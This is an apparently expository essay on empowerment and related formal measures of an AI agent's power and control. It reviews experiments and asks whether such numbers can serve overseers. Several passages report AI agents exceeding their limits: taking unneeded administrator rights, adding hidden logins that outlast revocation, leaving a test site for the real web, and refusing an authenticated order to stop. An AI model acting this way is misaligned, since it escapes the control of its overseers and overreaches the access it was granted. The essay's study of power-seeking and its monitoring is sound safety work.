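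Dropping details in this way loses no information about the agent's choices. The data-processing inequality becomes an equality when the coarser description keeps everything the finer one reveals about those choices. The method therefore removes wall colours and background noise without anyone having to list them. The proofs assume that the agent can observe the full state and that the network's guesses are as good as possible, so the method can't detect an effect that no sensor records.

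The method also can't identify which of the things an agent controls are important. It would keep hunger in the description because the Craftax agent can affect its own hunger, and it would also keep a joint angle that the robot can set to a thousandth of a degree. It selects what the agent can influence, and much of the objection was that this differs from what matters.

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) apply empowerment to an agent's own model of the world. The actions are edits to the model, such as adding, removing or refining a concept, and the outcome is the model the agent has later. What they call representational empowerment is high when edits can reliably lead to many different models. Different models can support the same behaviour, so in practice they compare models by which of a set of goals the agent can achieve with them. By the data-processing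 inequality, the result is at most the value computed from the models themselves, and it depends on which goals are in the set.

An experiment tested the idea on 70 people, who had to work out how flasks in an alchemy game affected one another. Before each intervention, participants chose whether to see the results at coarse, medium or fine resolution. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and their use of medium grew from task to task. After the interventions, they had to bring about particular outcomes, such as setting one flask's weight to level 3. People who used medium more achieved somewhat more of these goals, although the correlation was weak (0.24).

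Representational empowerment predicted these choices of resolution better than ordinary empowerment or information gain did, but ordinary empowerment better predicted which flask and property people chose to change. The result fits the idea that people choose a level of detail good enough for what they want to do. It is less useful to someone who wants a measure that doesn't depend on goals, because medium resolution was right for those particular goals at that level of noise.

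A broad set of goals is a weaker commitment than a single goal, and a measure that needs some judgement about what matters may still be useful. For example, people can more easily agree that an agent's control over bank accounts should count than agree on what should happen to the money.

### Whose description an overseer should use

The agent's own sensors are a poor choice when an overseer wants to limit the agent's empowerment. A company could bring a robot under an empowerment cap by removing its camera and position sensors, even though its arms would be as strong as before. An agent might also have large effects on people it never observes, and a measurement based on its own sensors would leave those effects out.

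Suppose an adviser can only send messages, and its only input is what its user types. The user's location, savings and friendships may all depend on its advice without appearing in the conversation, so empowerment calculated from that input would miss these effects. Oberman models such an adviser and measures its power by how far it can shift the course of the user's states and actions from what they would have been without it. This measure isn't empowerment, but an overseer calculating empowerment could also define the outcome as the states and actions of the people the agent affects.

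The description also has to include things that matter to people even if they can't perceive them, because an odourless gas or a hidden copy of a password file can do harm before anyone notices it.

By the data-processing inequality, the fullest description of the future never gives a lower number than a coarser one, but trivial control then makes up most of the total. Suppose an agent writes reports of 1,000 characters, which give it 6,570 bits, and then gains the ability to open the gates of a dam. If the description records the gates only as open or shut, the total rises by at most one bit, so a cap high enough to allow the reports would hardly limit the agent's control of the dam.

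Reporting a separate number for each part of the world would make the change visible, because control over the dam would rise from zero to 1 bit. But someone would have to choose the parts, and any part they forgot would count as zero.

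## Whether one number can stand in for many resources

The argument for replacing a list of resources with empowerment is that resources matter because they widen the range of things their holder can bring about, and empowerment measures this range. An agent's empowerment should therefore rise whenever it gains a resource, even one that nobody thought to list.

*Empowerment — An Introduction* supports the claim about resources with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't imagine their whole lives with and without it to decide this. They would also rather be rich than poor, and free than in prison. The paper's proposed explanation is that owning a corkscrew, being rich and being free all leave a person better prepared.

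Sometimes a resource is valuable because of its quality, which empowerment leaves out. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can help more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. But someone with three poor offers can accept any one of them or none, which makes four outcomes, or 2 bits, while someone with a single excellent offer has only two outcomes, or 1 bit.

Empowerment measures what an agent can bring about only among outcomes that are in the description and within the horizon, and it depends on what the agent is assumed to know. State-dependent empowerment, for example, already includes what an agent could do with passwords it doesn't know, so stealing one doesn't increase it, even though a password would be near the top of any list of resources. The theft changes the number only in versions that account for what the agent knows or what it actually does.

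### Blocks as stairs and as obstacles

The best evidence that empowerment can pick out useful things without being given a list of them comes from Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). They put agents in a Minecraft-inspired world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. An agent could pick up one block at a time, then put it down elsewhere or destroy it.

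The agent had one of three kinds of body: one could climb a step one block high, one could not climb, and one could fly. Before each move, the agent simulated every available action. From each resulting state, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different places where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count. Only the agent's own location counted as an outcome, so blocks had no value in themselves.

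After 1,000 turns, one could tell from the blocks alone which body the agent had. The climbing agent dug down and stacked the blocks into staircases. The flying agent cleared the central column and destroyed the blocks, which got in its way. The agent that couldn't climb usually left everything alone, because it could never have got out of a hole.

Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each body would have had in the others' worlds. The climber's finished world gave the other two bodies less empowerment than it gave the climber, and the flyer's world suited the others badly. A list that counted earth blocks as a resource would have worked for the climber but not the flyer, while the same empowerment formula worked for both.

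In another world, a stream of lava separated each agent from most of the land. Nearly every agent soon took a block from a safe distance away, placed it over the lava and crossed. The agents compared only their next actions and did not plan a bridge in advance. Picking up the block was already worthwhile because it put more places within reach.

Empowerment counts the states an agent can reach, even if reaching one would cut it off from others. The agent that couldn't climb, for example, included in its estimate all the places it could reach by digging down, although it never went there because it would have been stuck. Money is similar, since spending it on one thing rules out the others. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which an agent can return.

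These experiments, like the gathering of wood and tools in Craftax, show that an agent seeking empowerment will acquire useful things. The substitution argument depends on the reverse, that acquiring useful things always raises empowerment noticeably. In a third world, where lava slowly spread, the estimates for the agent's possible actions at first ranged only from about 55 to 65 places. That difference is a quarter of a bit, so sampling error could easily change which action came out highest. It could also hide the increase in empowerment from a small resource.

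### Estimating the empowerment of agents that write text

Song and colleagues studied agents built on language models, with a method they call EELMA. It estimates effective empowerment, the information carried by the choices an agent actually makes. It takes one action at a time and looks at a state some random number of steps later. The estimate is the average of

log₂ [P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state)]

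If knowing the action doesn't help to predict what follows, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

These probabilities are hard to estimate by counting when the states are texts, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. EELMA uses a pretrained language model to turn each text into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that mean the same thing. It then trains two scoring functions to pick, from a batch of texts, the one that actually came later. The first uses only the present text, and the second also uses the action. Subtracting the first score from the second approximates the logarithm above.

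Each of the two contrastive tasks gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between the two lower bounds isn't a bound on the difference between the two mutual informations. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias can remain. Some of their estimates are negative, which true mutual information never is.

In the first tests, on games where empowerment could be calculated directly, the method's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. In a grid, an agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment. It had more when there was a way out, and more still when it was shut in by boxes it could move, although nothing in the method specified that movable boxes were useful.

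The method handled rewording less well. When a language model rephrased the state descriptions, the estimates for the grid remained about as accurate, but in one comparison on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the average estimate fell from 0.22 bits to 0.03, against a true value of 0.30.

Changes to the agent also affected its estimated empowerment. Without an instruction to reason step by step before acting, the estimate fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three responses raised the Tower of Hanoi figure from about 0.3 to 0.4. Memory and reasoning time, which a company might well list as resources, raise only effective empowerment because they don't change which moves the game allows, while movable boxes raise potential empowerment too.

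### Empowerment and success on the web

Song and colleagues then tried four models on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites built to resemble real ones. They compared estimated empowerment with the agents' average reward, which was higher for tasks completed in fewer steps. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.94 on a code repository, a forum and a shop's administration pages, but the shopping site showed no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could navigate the shop well enough but had trouble reasoning about prices.

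With all four sites pooled, the correlation fell to 0.39, though none of five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages an agent visited, exceeded 0.16. The drop matters because a number that replaces a list of resources has to compare different kinds of access. GPT-4o scored 0.69 bits on the shopping site and 0.46 on the administration pages, and the other two models with published figures also scored higher as customers. An administrator can change things in a shop that a customer can't, so most overseers would rank administrator access higher.

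The model Qwen2.5-32B had fairly high empowerment on the forum but did poorly at the tasks. In 41% of its runs, it had left the test site for outside pages, often the real Reddit. This inflated the estimate as a predictor of success, but a high number would have been useful to someone watching for access that an agent wasn't meant to have.

The result on a second benchmark, τ-bench, is harder to defend. Three sizes of Qwen model ranked in the same order by empowerment and by reward in the airline tasks, but in opposite orders in the retail tasks. In the retail tasks, all three models nearly always failed, and the smaller ones made up a variety of invalid commands. Different commands produced different error messages, so the choice of command carried information about what came next, which the method counted as influence.

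### What happened when an agent logged in

The experiment closest to the idea of an unlisted resource removed the automatic login from the administration site, so the agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step, and in none of 20 when it could not. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 runs.

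Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.09. The method used no list of resources and no reward for logging in. Song and colleagues suggest that such scores could help detect an agent taking administrator privileges or entering a restricted area, without anyone describing these actions beforehand.

This is encouraging, but the result is a difference between averages for one kind of event, which the researchers knew to look for. They don't report how often harmless actions scored just as high, which someone monitoring an agent would need to know. Like other estimates from recordings, this one misses access the agent hasn't yet used.

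A high score for an action means that the action makes a large difference to what follows. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the futures that follow the action and the futures that usually follow from that state, much like the score each action gets in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Suppose an agent deletes its own account one time in eight, and nothing more can happen afterwards. No other action leads to that future, so deletion scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits, even though it leaves the agent with no options. To find out whether the agent has gained a resource, one would have to compare its empowerment before and after the action.

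### Why resources don't add up

Even with perfect measurement, empowerment in bits grows more slowly than a count of resources. Going from 8 possible outcomes to 16 adds 1 bit, and so does going from one million to two million. If an agent can transfer any whole number of dollars up to its balance, it has about 10 bits of control over the transfer with a thousand dollars, 20 with a million and 30 with a billion. An agent with a billion dollars that takes another million gains 0.0014 bits.

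The logarithm lets the values of unrelated resources be added. If one resource offers 8 outcomes and an unrelated one offers 4, together they offer 32, which in bits is 3 + 2 = 5. A lamp switch adds 1 bit whether the agent already had 8 outcomes or a million, although it adds 8 outcomes in the first case and a million in the second.

A resource adds to empowerment only if the agent can use it before the horizon. Suppose the horizon is one minute and the woman in the locked room needs five minutes to open the cabinet that holds the key. The key then adds nothing to the places she can be a minute from now. As Klyubin and colleagues observed, empowerment jumps once the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach an object it can use. But if the key is on the table and she has time to pick it up and leave, her empowerment already includes the corridor, so taking the key doesn't increase it.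 An overseer who waited for her empowerment to rise when she took the key would miss both cases.

Resources that open the same options count only once. A key that always works lets the woman reach the corridor, so a lockpick for the same door adds nothing to her empowerment. But the lockpick matters to a guard, because confiscating the key no longer keeps her in.

A rough estimate can reflect the spare even when the exact calculation doesn't. In the block world, the sampling method was more likely to find a place if several action sequences led there. Salge and colleagues considered this an advantage because such places are harder to lose. If one random sequence in a thousand reaches the corridor, 1,000 samples will find it 63% of the time. If the lockpick raises that to two in a thousand, the chance rises to 86%.

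Some resources are useful only in combination. Suppose a vault opens only when someone turns two keys together. An agent with one key, and no way to get the other before the horizon, has no control over the vault, but an agent with both keys has 1 bit. Whichever key the agent gets second appears to be worth the whole bit, so neither key has a fixed value of its own. If someone stole the first key before the agent could get the second, the agent's empowerment wouldn't change.

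Something like this may have happened in the login experiment. Valid passwords scored clearly higher than invalid ones, but the difference for usernames was smaller and could have been due to chance. Song and colleagues suggest this is because a correct username is no use without the correct password. The username test was also weak because it included only 22 invalid usernames.

### Whether people want resources for the options they give

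Some writers make a much bolder claim, that human drives for power, knowledge, status and even fun derive from empowerment. They reason that people reproduce only decades after birth, too far off for a brain to plan towards, so we evolved drives towards things that help with almost any distant goal. Sexual desire is the main exception they allow. If they are right, an AI system could serve people well by increasing their empowerment, and would need to learn far less about their particular values.

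One objection is that "derive" can refer to a desire's evolutionary origin or to a person's reason for having it. Evolution may have made people enjoy play and company because these tended to increase their options, but it doesn't follow that people want them for that reason. Children play long before they know that playing is useful, and most adults want to have fun for its own sake.

Another objection is that people also want to use up their options. Someone who saves money all her life and never spends any has kept her options open to no purpose. A protester who chains herself to a tree wants to be temporarily unable to leave. A machine designed only to maximize people's empowerment would oppose both the spending and the chaining. Defenders reply that their claim is about long-term goals, and that much spending converts one kind of power into another, as when a dinner with friends strengthens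 a friendship. They accept that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception, and would have the machine learn such short-term wants separately.

Critics also imagine a person at a machine that scrambles whatever she types and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her actions would send an enormous amount of information into the future, but she couldn't use them to get anything she wanted. State-dependent empowerment would count all of this as control, just as it counts unknown passwords, so it matters whether the number is meant to measure what she could cause or what she could achieve on purpose.

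To limit an agent, an overseer needs only the claim that resources provide options, whatever the reason anyone wants them, and not the bolder claim. People value other things too, which is a serious problem for a machine whose only aim is to empower them but a much smaller one for a measure of control.

### Comparing what an agent took with what it needed

The alternative is to look at the resources directly. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) made language models the administrators of an isolated Linux computer and gave them ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. They defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. An agent may have administrator rights if its task requires them. But if it is asked to create a user who can only read the logs, and it also gives itself permanent administrator rights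 without a password, that counts as power-seeking.

Azarm and colleagues describe this as measuring the gap between what an agent acquired and the minimum it needed. In practice, they used a language model to check each record for unnecessary actions in five categories: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment. The main result is the share of tasks with a violation, so a model that kept one extra file would count the same as one that took over the machine.

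Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, the judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can recognize blatant cases. Whether it catches subtler ones is less certain, because the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks it had passed, found no violations there, and assumed the rest were fine.

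The results also depend on what people consider necessary. The researchers found early versions of the judge too strict, so they adjusted it to ignore unneeded administrator commands where these were standard practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest rate, often started on later tasks from the list before being asked, which the researchers attributed partly to confusion. Several models refused an authenticated order to abandon their work. Although the definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, the researchers recorded these refusals separately and left them out of the rates.

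The table compares the two approaches in simple cases. It assumes that the judge knows what the task requires and that empowerment covers what the agent could do to the company's systems and money by the end of the task.

| What the agent does | Change in empowerment | Comparison with need |
|---|---|---|
| Gets administrator rights that its task requires | Large rise | No violation |
| Already has those rights, and adds a hidden second way to log in | None | Violation |
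| Takes one of two keys to a vault, with the other out of reach | None | Violation |
| Has a billion dollars and takes another million | 0.0014 bits | Violation |
| Persuades an employee to run any command it sends | Rise, if the calculation includes the employee | Violation, if the judge recognizes this as a resource |

The hidden login resembles one of the benchmark's own examples, in which a model asked to configure remote access also adds its own key to the administrator's account. The key gives the model no new access when it is added, but it matters because it would still work after someone revoked the model's rights. An empowerment calculation would include this only if its horizon extended past the revocation.

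Comparing acquisitions with needs has the opposite weakness. If an agent's task requires control of every server in the company, the agent can take that control without a violation, and it will get the same result as an agent that was asked to rename a file and took only the access it needed.

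## Empowerment compared with other formal measures of power

Researchers have proposed several other formal measures of an agent's power. Like empowerment, most start from the set of futures the agent can bring about, but they differ in how they reduce this set to a number.

### When one set of futures contains another

Oberman ranks one state at least as high as another if it allows every future the other allows. The ordering is for agents that value later rewards less than earlier ones, and a future is a record of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state and what it does there. One set of futures contains another exactly when it allows a total reward at least as high for every way of assigning rewards. Oberman counts empowerment among the monotone measures, which never fall when futures are added and so respect the ordering.

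If a new robot can produce every distribution of final states that an older model can, its empowerment over the final state is at least as high. The new robot can reproduce the results of whatever skills give the older model its empowerment, with the same probabilities, so its choices can carry at least as many bits.

The claim can fail for the futures that Oberman uses, because a record of discounted time doesn't show when things happened. Suppose each minute counts half as much as the one before, and a woman can press a button only once, at the start. Pressing lights the first lamp for one minute, after which it stays off. With a second lamp, pressing has an even chance of turning the light on for good and otherwise does nothing. Pressing gives the same average amount of discounted light with either lamp, so the two sets of futures are identical. But one minute ahead, her empowerment is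 1 bit over the first lamp and 0.32 bits over the second. Two minutes ahead, it is zero over the first and still 0.32 bits over the second.

Ji and colleagues' random-clock version of empowerment avoids this problem if the clock matches the discounting, since it depends only on discounted time. Oberman's ordering also can't rank two different starting states in the same world, because his futures include the starting state and so the two states never share a future. He mostly compares the same state under different amounts of outside influence, where this doesn't matter.

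### Oberman's four conditions

Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power between a person and an AI adviser:

1. It doesn't depend on a probability distribution over possible rewards.
2. It tracks the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
3. It is zero when the adviser's messages change nothing, and it equals the power of an agent acting directly when the person always obeys.
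4. It supports subtraction, so that one can express a person's loss as the gap between what she could originally attain and what she attains now.

Oberman writes that empowerment meets the first two conditions but fails the fourth, because it doesn't depend on what the person wants. A loss of 2 bits might mean that a dimmer with eight settings has become an ordinary switch, or that three of a building's four exits are now locked. We can't tell from the number which happened, or whether the person minded.

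The objection is strongest when the aim is to protect people. Oberman himself applies the fourth condition only to the person's power, and his measure of the adviser's power counts both good and bad shifts in events. Someone who wants to know how much control an AI agent has likewise doesn't need to measure anyone's loss.

### POWER and its reward distribution

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Here a goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Then

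POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × avg[V*(s) − R(s)]

where the average is over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can choose among k permanent end states, each with a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Its POWER is the average value of the best of k draws, k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one end state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The empowerment of the delivery driver with two towns alternated between 1 bit and zero, but his POWER is steadier. As γ approaches 1, it approaches 7/12 wherever he is, because he spends half his time in the better of the two towns and half at the depot.

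The reward distribution lets the measure reflect what is worth reaching. If only the woman's location could ever matter, we could give every setting of her lamp the same reward, and a finer dimmer would no longer increase her POWER. But the choice of distribution can also determine which situations count as powerful. If the only possible reward is for being in a particular dead end, an agent stuck there has the highest POWER possible. Oberman cites critics who object that theorems about AI agents seeking power depend mostly on the choice of distribution.

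*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* ranks many pairs of states that plain containment leaves unranked. Suppose one state's set of futures contains a copy of another's, meaning that renaming some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Then, for any reward distribution, the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER in at least half of the possible ways to reshuffle which state gets which reward. This result counts every reshuffling equally, but the paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so real rewards are not arbitrary.

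Oberman also objects that POWER mixes control with luck. An agent that receives high rewards whatever it does has high POWER but no influence. Even when rewards are drawn uniformly, an agent with no choice scores 1/2, so judging how much control a low score reflects requires knowing this baseline.

POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function. By this measure, a person has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket wins. State-dependent empowerment similarly counts passwords the agent doesn't know. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a version for agents with limited knowledge. Its example has five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find because only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to each. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2,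 one that has found the three easy end states scores 3/4, and one that knows about all five scores 5/6.

### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power for AI systems to protect and increase. They start from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, they ask how likely she would be to attain it if she were pursuing it. This capability, C(g), is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the average capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount slightly below 1, and it is zero if the process has ended without success. Individual power is then

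I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all goals on the list

Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals she pursues has log₂ k bits of power, the same as her empowerment if she can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty. The exponent ζ (zeta), applied to each goal's probability of success, gives extra weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, a person with a 90% chance at one goal and 10% at another has a sum of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while a person with a 50% chance at each has only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

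Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. For example, adding an unattainable goal must not change a person's power, and their total power across two unconnected situations must be the sum of their power in each. Another axiom requires that shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so ζ must be above 1. They argue that 2 is a natural choice.

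They also prove that, for a single choice in which each possible outcome is a goal, individual power is at least as large as empowerment if ζ is 1 and the person always chooses the best action for her goal. This may not hold if she makes mistakes, because capability depends on a model of how she actually behaves.

Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 21 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. With ζ = 2, her individual power peaks at 2.46 bits with 20 options. With 100 options it falls to 1.61 bits, because she picks the one she wants only 17.5% of the time. Her empowerment rises from 4.32 to 6.64 bits over the same range. Adding options can therefore reduce individual power, and two people with the same options can have different amounts of it.

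### One switch scored three ways

The woman in the locked room can press her lamp switch once, and the lamp then keeps its setting. For POWER, the rewards for light and dark are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. For individual power, "light" and "dark" are the only goals, with ζ = 2 and no discount. In every row, she presses the position labelled with what she wants.

| Switch | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power |
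|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Does the opposite one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.63 | 0.70 bits |
| Has no effect; the lamp comes on half the time | 0 | 0.50 | −1 bit |
| Has no effect; the lamp stays off | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always does the opposite, which she doesn't know | 1 bit | 0.67 | Minus infinity |

Each of the three measures is highest with the working switch, lower with the faulty one, and lowest with no control. The fault removes 47% of her empowerment and 30% of her individual power, but only 20% of the amount by which her POWER exceeds that of someone with no control.

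A person whose lamp always stays off is certain to get "dark" if she wants it, so her individual power is higher than if the lamp were equally likely to be on or off. If the switch is reversed, she never gets what she wants, but her empowerment and POWER are still at their maximum because she could get it by pressing the other position.

The measures also scale differently for agents with many options. If an agent can reach a million outcomes with certainty instead of a thousand, its empowerment doubles, and so does its individual power if every outcome is a goal. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, its POWER rises only from 0.999 to 0.999999.

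### From attaining goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and the path that events then take. It measures how much someone watching could learn about what she wants. They prove that

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

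Here empowerment is the closed-loop form measured over whole paths, and the directed information is what the person's own behaviour generates.

The floor comes from imagining an observer who sees which goal the person attained and guesses that she was pursuing it. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and no path satisfies two of them. If she fails with average probability e, the observer is wrong at most that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are this good. With ζ = 1 and no discount, it gives

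goal revelation ≥ log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

as long as she does at least as well as chance. Otherwise the floor is zero. For the switch that fails one time in ten, N is 2 and e is 0.1, so the floor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. This equals her empowerment, so all four quantities in the chain are the same. With a higher ζ, the floor is lower.

Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The proof requires directed information because her actions may also respond to events, as the man with the curtains responds to the dark. The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over all behaviours, including hers.

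The chain, read from right to left, limits what an agent with low empowerment can achieve. For example, an agent with 1 bit of empowerment that is assigned one of 1,024 mutually exclusive goals at random has at most about a 16% chance of achieving it. But the chain does not limit how reliably the agent could achieve one particular goal.

Empowerment may be much larger than goal revelation, the information a person's behaviour gives about her goal. If she has N possible goals, her behaviour can reveal at most log₂ N bits about which one she is pursuing, even if she could influence much more. Some of her influence, such as through random exploration, may also have nothing to do with her goal. Several goals may lead to the same behaviour, which reduces goal revelation further. If a hundred goals produce only two distinct behaviours, her path can reveal at most 1 bit about which goal she has.

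### Nine bits of control and no attainable goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which empowerment favours the worse of two situations. A person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms and wants to enter one of them. She also has a board of seven switches. She has three steps, and a robot decides whether the switches or the doors respond to her.

If the robot activates the board, she can flip any of the seven switches or wait at each step. That makes eight choices per step and 8³ = 512 possible paths over three steps, so her empowerment is 9 bits. The doors don't open, and she can't attain any of her goals. If the robot activates the doors instead, she can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub. That makes 13 paths, so her empowerment is only log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, even though she can attain every goal with certainty. Goal revelation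 is zero with the board and 2 bits, its maximum, with the doors.

A robot that maximized her empowerment would therefore choose the board. Adding switches widens the gap without limit, and with 1,023 of them the board would give her 30 bits. The board still gives her more empowerment when only final states are counted. With seven switches she can leave the board in 64 settings, which is 6 bits, while with the doors she can end in five places, which is 2.32 bits.

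Neither set of futures contains the other, so Oberman's ordering allows measures to rank them differently. Empowerment would give the right answer if the description of the future included only her location. Individual power gives the right answer because its list of goals includes only the rooms. If the list also included every setting of the board, her individual power would be 6 bits with the board and 2.32 with the doors. Someone has to decide that the switches don't matter and leave them out of either the description or the list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different list gives different numbers.

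### The scrambled interface

Revealing a goal is also different from attaining it. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and a working interface lets her attain the one she is pursuing 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the interface fails in a way that doesn't depend on her goal. If someone swaps the connections, pursuing either goal brings about the other one 90% of the time.

Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal equally well. Empowerment also stays the same, because relabelling actions doesn't change it. Her chance of success falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero. A person who discovered the swap could reverse her choices and recover her control, but the example holds her behaviour fixed.

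A robot that maximizes goal revelation therefore can't distinguish an interface that works from one that always does the wrong thing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that guarantees must start from attainment, because a measure that ignores whether outcomes match goals can't show that a person gets what she wants.

They also give a floor that a company could estimate from records of people using its system. It applies even when one path can satisfy several goals, and it needs only two figures: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing (P), and how many of the N goals an average path satisfies (K). Goal revelation is then at least

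P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

This formula compares the success rate P with K/N, the rate at which a path would satisfy a goal by chance. With four goals, a success rate of 90% and one goal satisfied per path, it gives a lower bound of 1.37 bits. But it still gives 0.42 bits if the system always steers people to one of the three goals they don't want, so anyone using it also has to check that P is above chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

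### How often the measures agree

Both examples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each action led to each outcome with a random probability. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and she always chose the action most likely to achieve it.

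Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, of which goal revelation made up 85%. The floor from individual power averaged 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor were in 41.8%. Picking one of the 50 states at random would produce agreement only 2% of the time, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the observed agreement to a coin flip. On average, the state with the most goal revelation had higher empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment, so empowerment was a fairly good guide to goal revelation in these environments.

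However, these environments made agreement more likely. Every outcome in them was a goal, so they contained nothing like the board, and they had no scrambled connections. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. An agent on the web has far more actions and outcomes than that, and most of the changes it can make there are not anyone's goal.

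### When more empowerment means more reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove a direct link between empowerment and reward, which they use to justify training assistants to raise people's empowerment. It concerns effective empowerment, here the information that a person's actions carry about later states, added up over time with a discount. Under their assumptions,

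average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how strongly the person favours better actions. Quadrupling her effective empowerment doubles the reward the theorem guarantees, though her actual reward may already have been higher than that.

The theorem needs four assumptions. Rewards are spread evenly over all states, so that no state is more likely to matter than another. Some combination of behaviour by the person and the assistant gives every state a chance of occurring. The person chooses better actions more often, following the formula for Boltzmann rationality. Finally, the horizon is long enough.

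The proof relies on what a person's actions reveal about her goal. If all her actions were equally good for every goal, she would choose among them at random, and her choices would reveal nothing about what she wanted. The more her choices reveal, the more they must affect her reward. Her goal determines how she behaves throughout, so the state of the world far enough ahead depends on her goal and hardly at all on any single action. An early action therefore carries at most as much information about the distant future as it does about her goal. In this limit, effective empowerment is much like a measure of how much her actions reveal about her goal.

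The guarantee is an average over possible rewards, so it doesn't protect any particular goal. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on vacation. An assistant that maximized only the family's options might discourage them from having the child.

The board with seven switches violates the assumption that rewards are spread evenly over all states. The person's four goals treat all 128 of the board's settings alike, so control over them brings her no reward. Under the assumption, each setting would have its own reward, and the board would be useful to her because she would have reason to prefer some settings to others.

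Effective empowerment solves part of the problem. While the board is active, a person who keeps trying the doors has an effective empowerment of zero, because her actions do nothing. Her effective empowerment is positive when the doors are active, so an assistant that maximized it would open them for her. But if she gave up and idly flipped switches, her actions could carry up to 3 bits about the next state at every step, and the assistant would have a reason to keep the board active and the doors shut.

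## Whether low empowerment means small effects

A company that limits an AI agent's empowerment wants to prevent serious harm, including kinds of harm nobody has thought of. The case for such a limit is a short argument:

1. An agent can have large effects only if it has a lot of control over the future.
2. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has.
3. Therefore, an agent with little empowerment can't have large effects.

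The idea that large effects need a lot of control fits most things people make. A builder putting up a house makes thousands of choices about what to cut and where to fix it. Someone who could make only two or three of those choices would barely change the site.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed penalizing empowerment as one of several ways to avoid side effects, but warned that the idea as written "would not quite work". In early 2017, a short post on an AI safety forum again suggested that minimizing empowerment might steer an agent away from intermediate goals with large effects. A commenter pointed out that an agent needs to have large effects on whatever its task concerns, and suggested minimizing its empowerment over everything else.

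### The button and the scribe

The 2016 paper gives two counterexamples. In one, an agent can either press a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes or leave it alone. With only two actions, the mutual information between its choice and the future is at most log₂ 2, or 1 bit, which is as much empowerment as the woman in the locked room has over her lamp.

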